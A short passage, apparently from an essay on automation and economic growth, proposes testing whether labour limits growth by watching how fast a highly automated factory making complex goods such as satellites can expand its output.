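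Testing the argument about labour will require an automated factory. The most informative case would be a factory that makes something as complicated as a satellite, employs few people, and has a buyer who wants more than it can produce. If its output still doubled only every few years, the machines, materials and product tests would be limiting growth, and more robots would not remove that limit.
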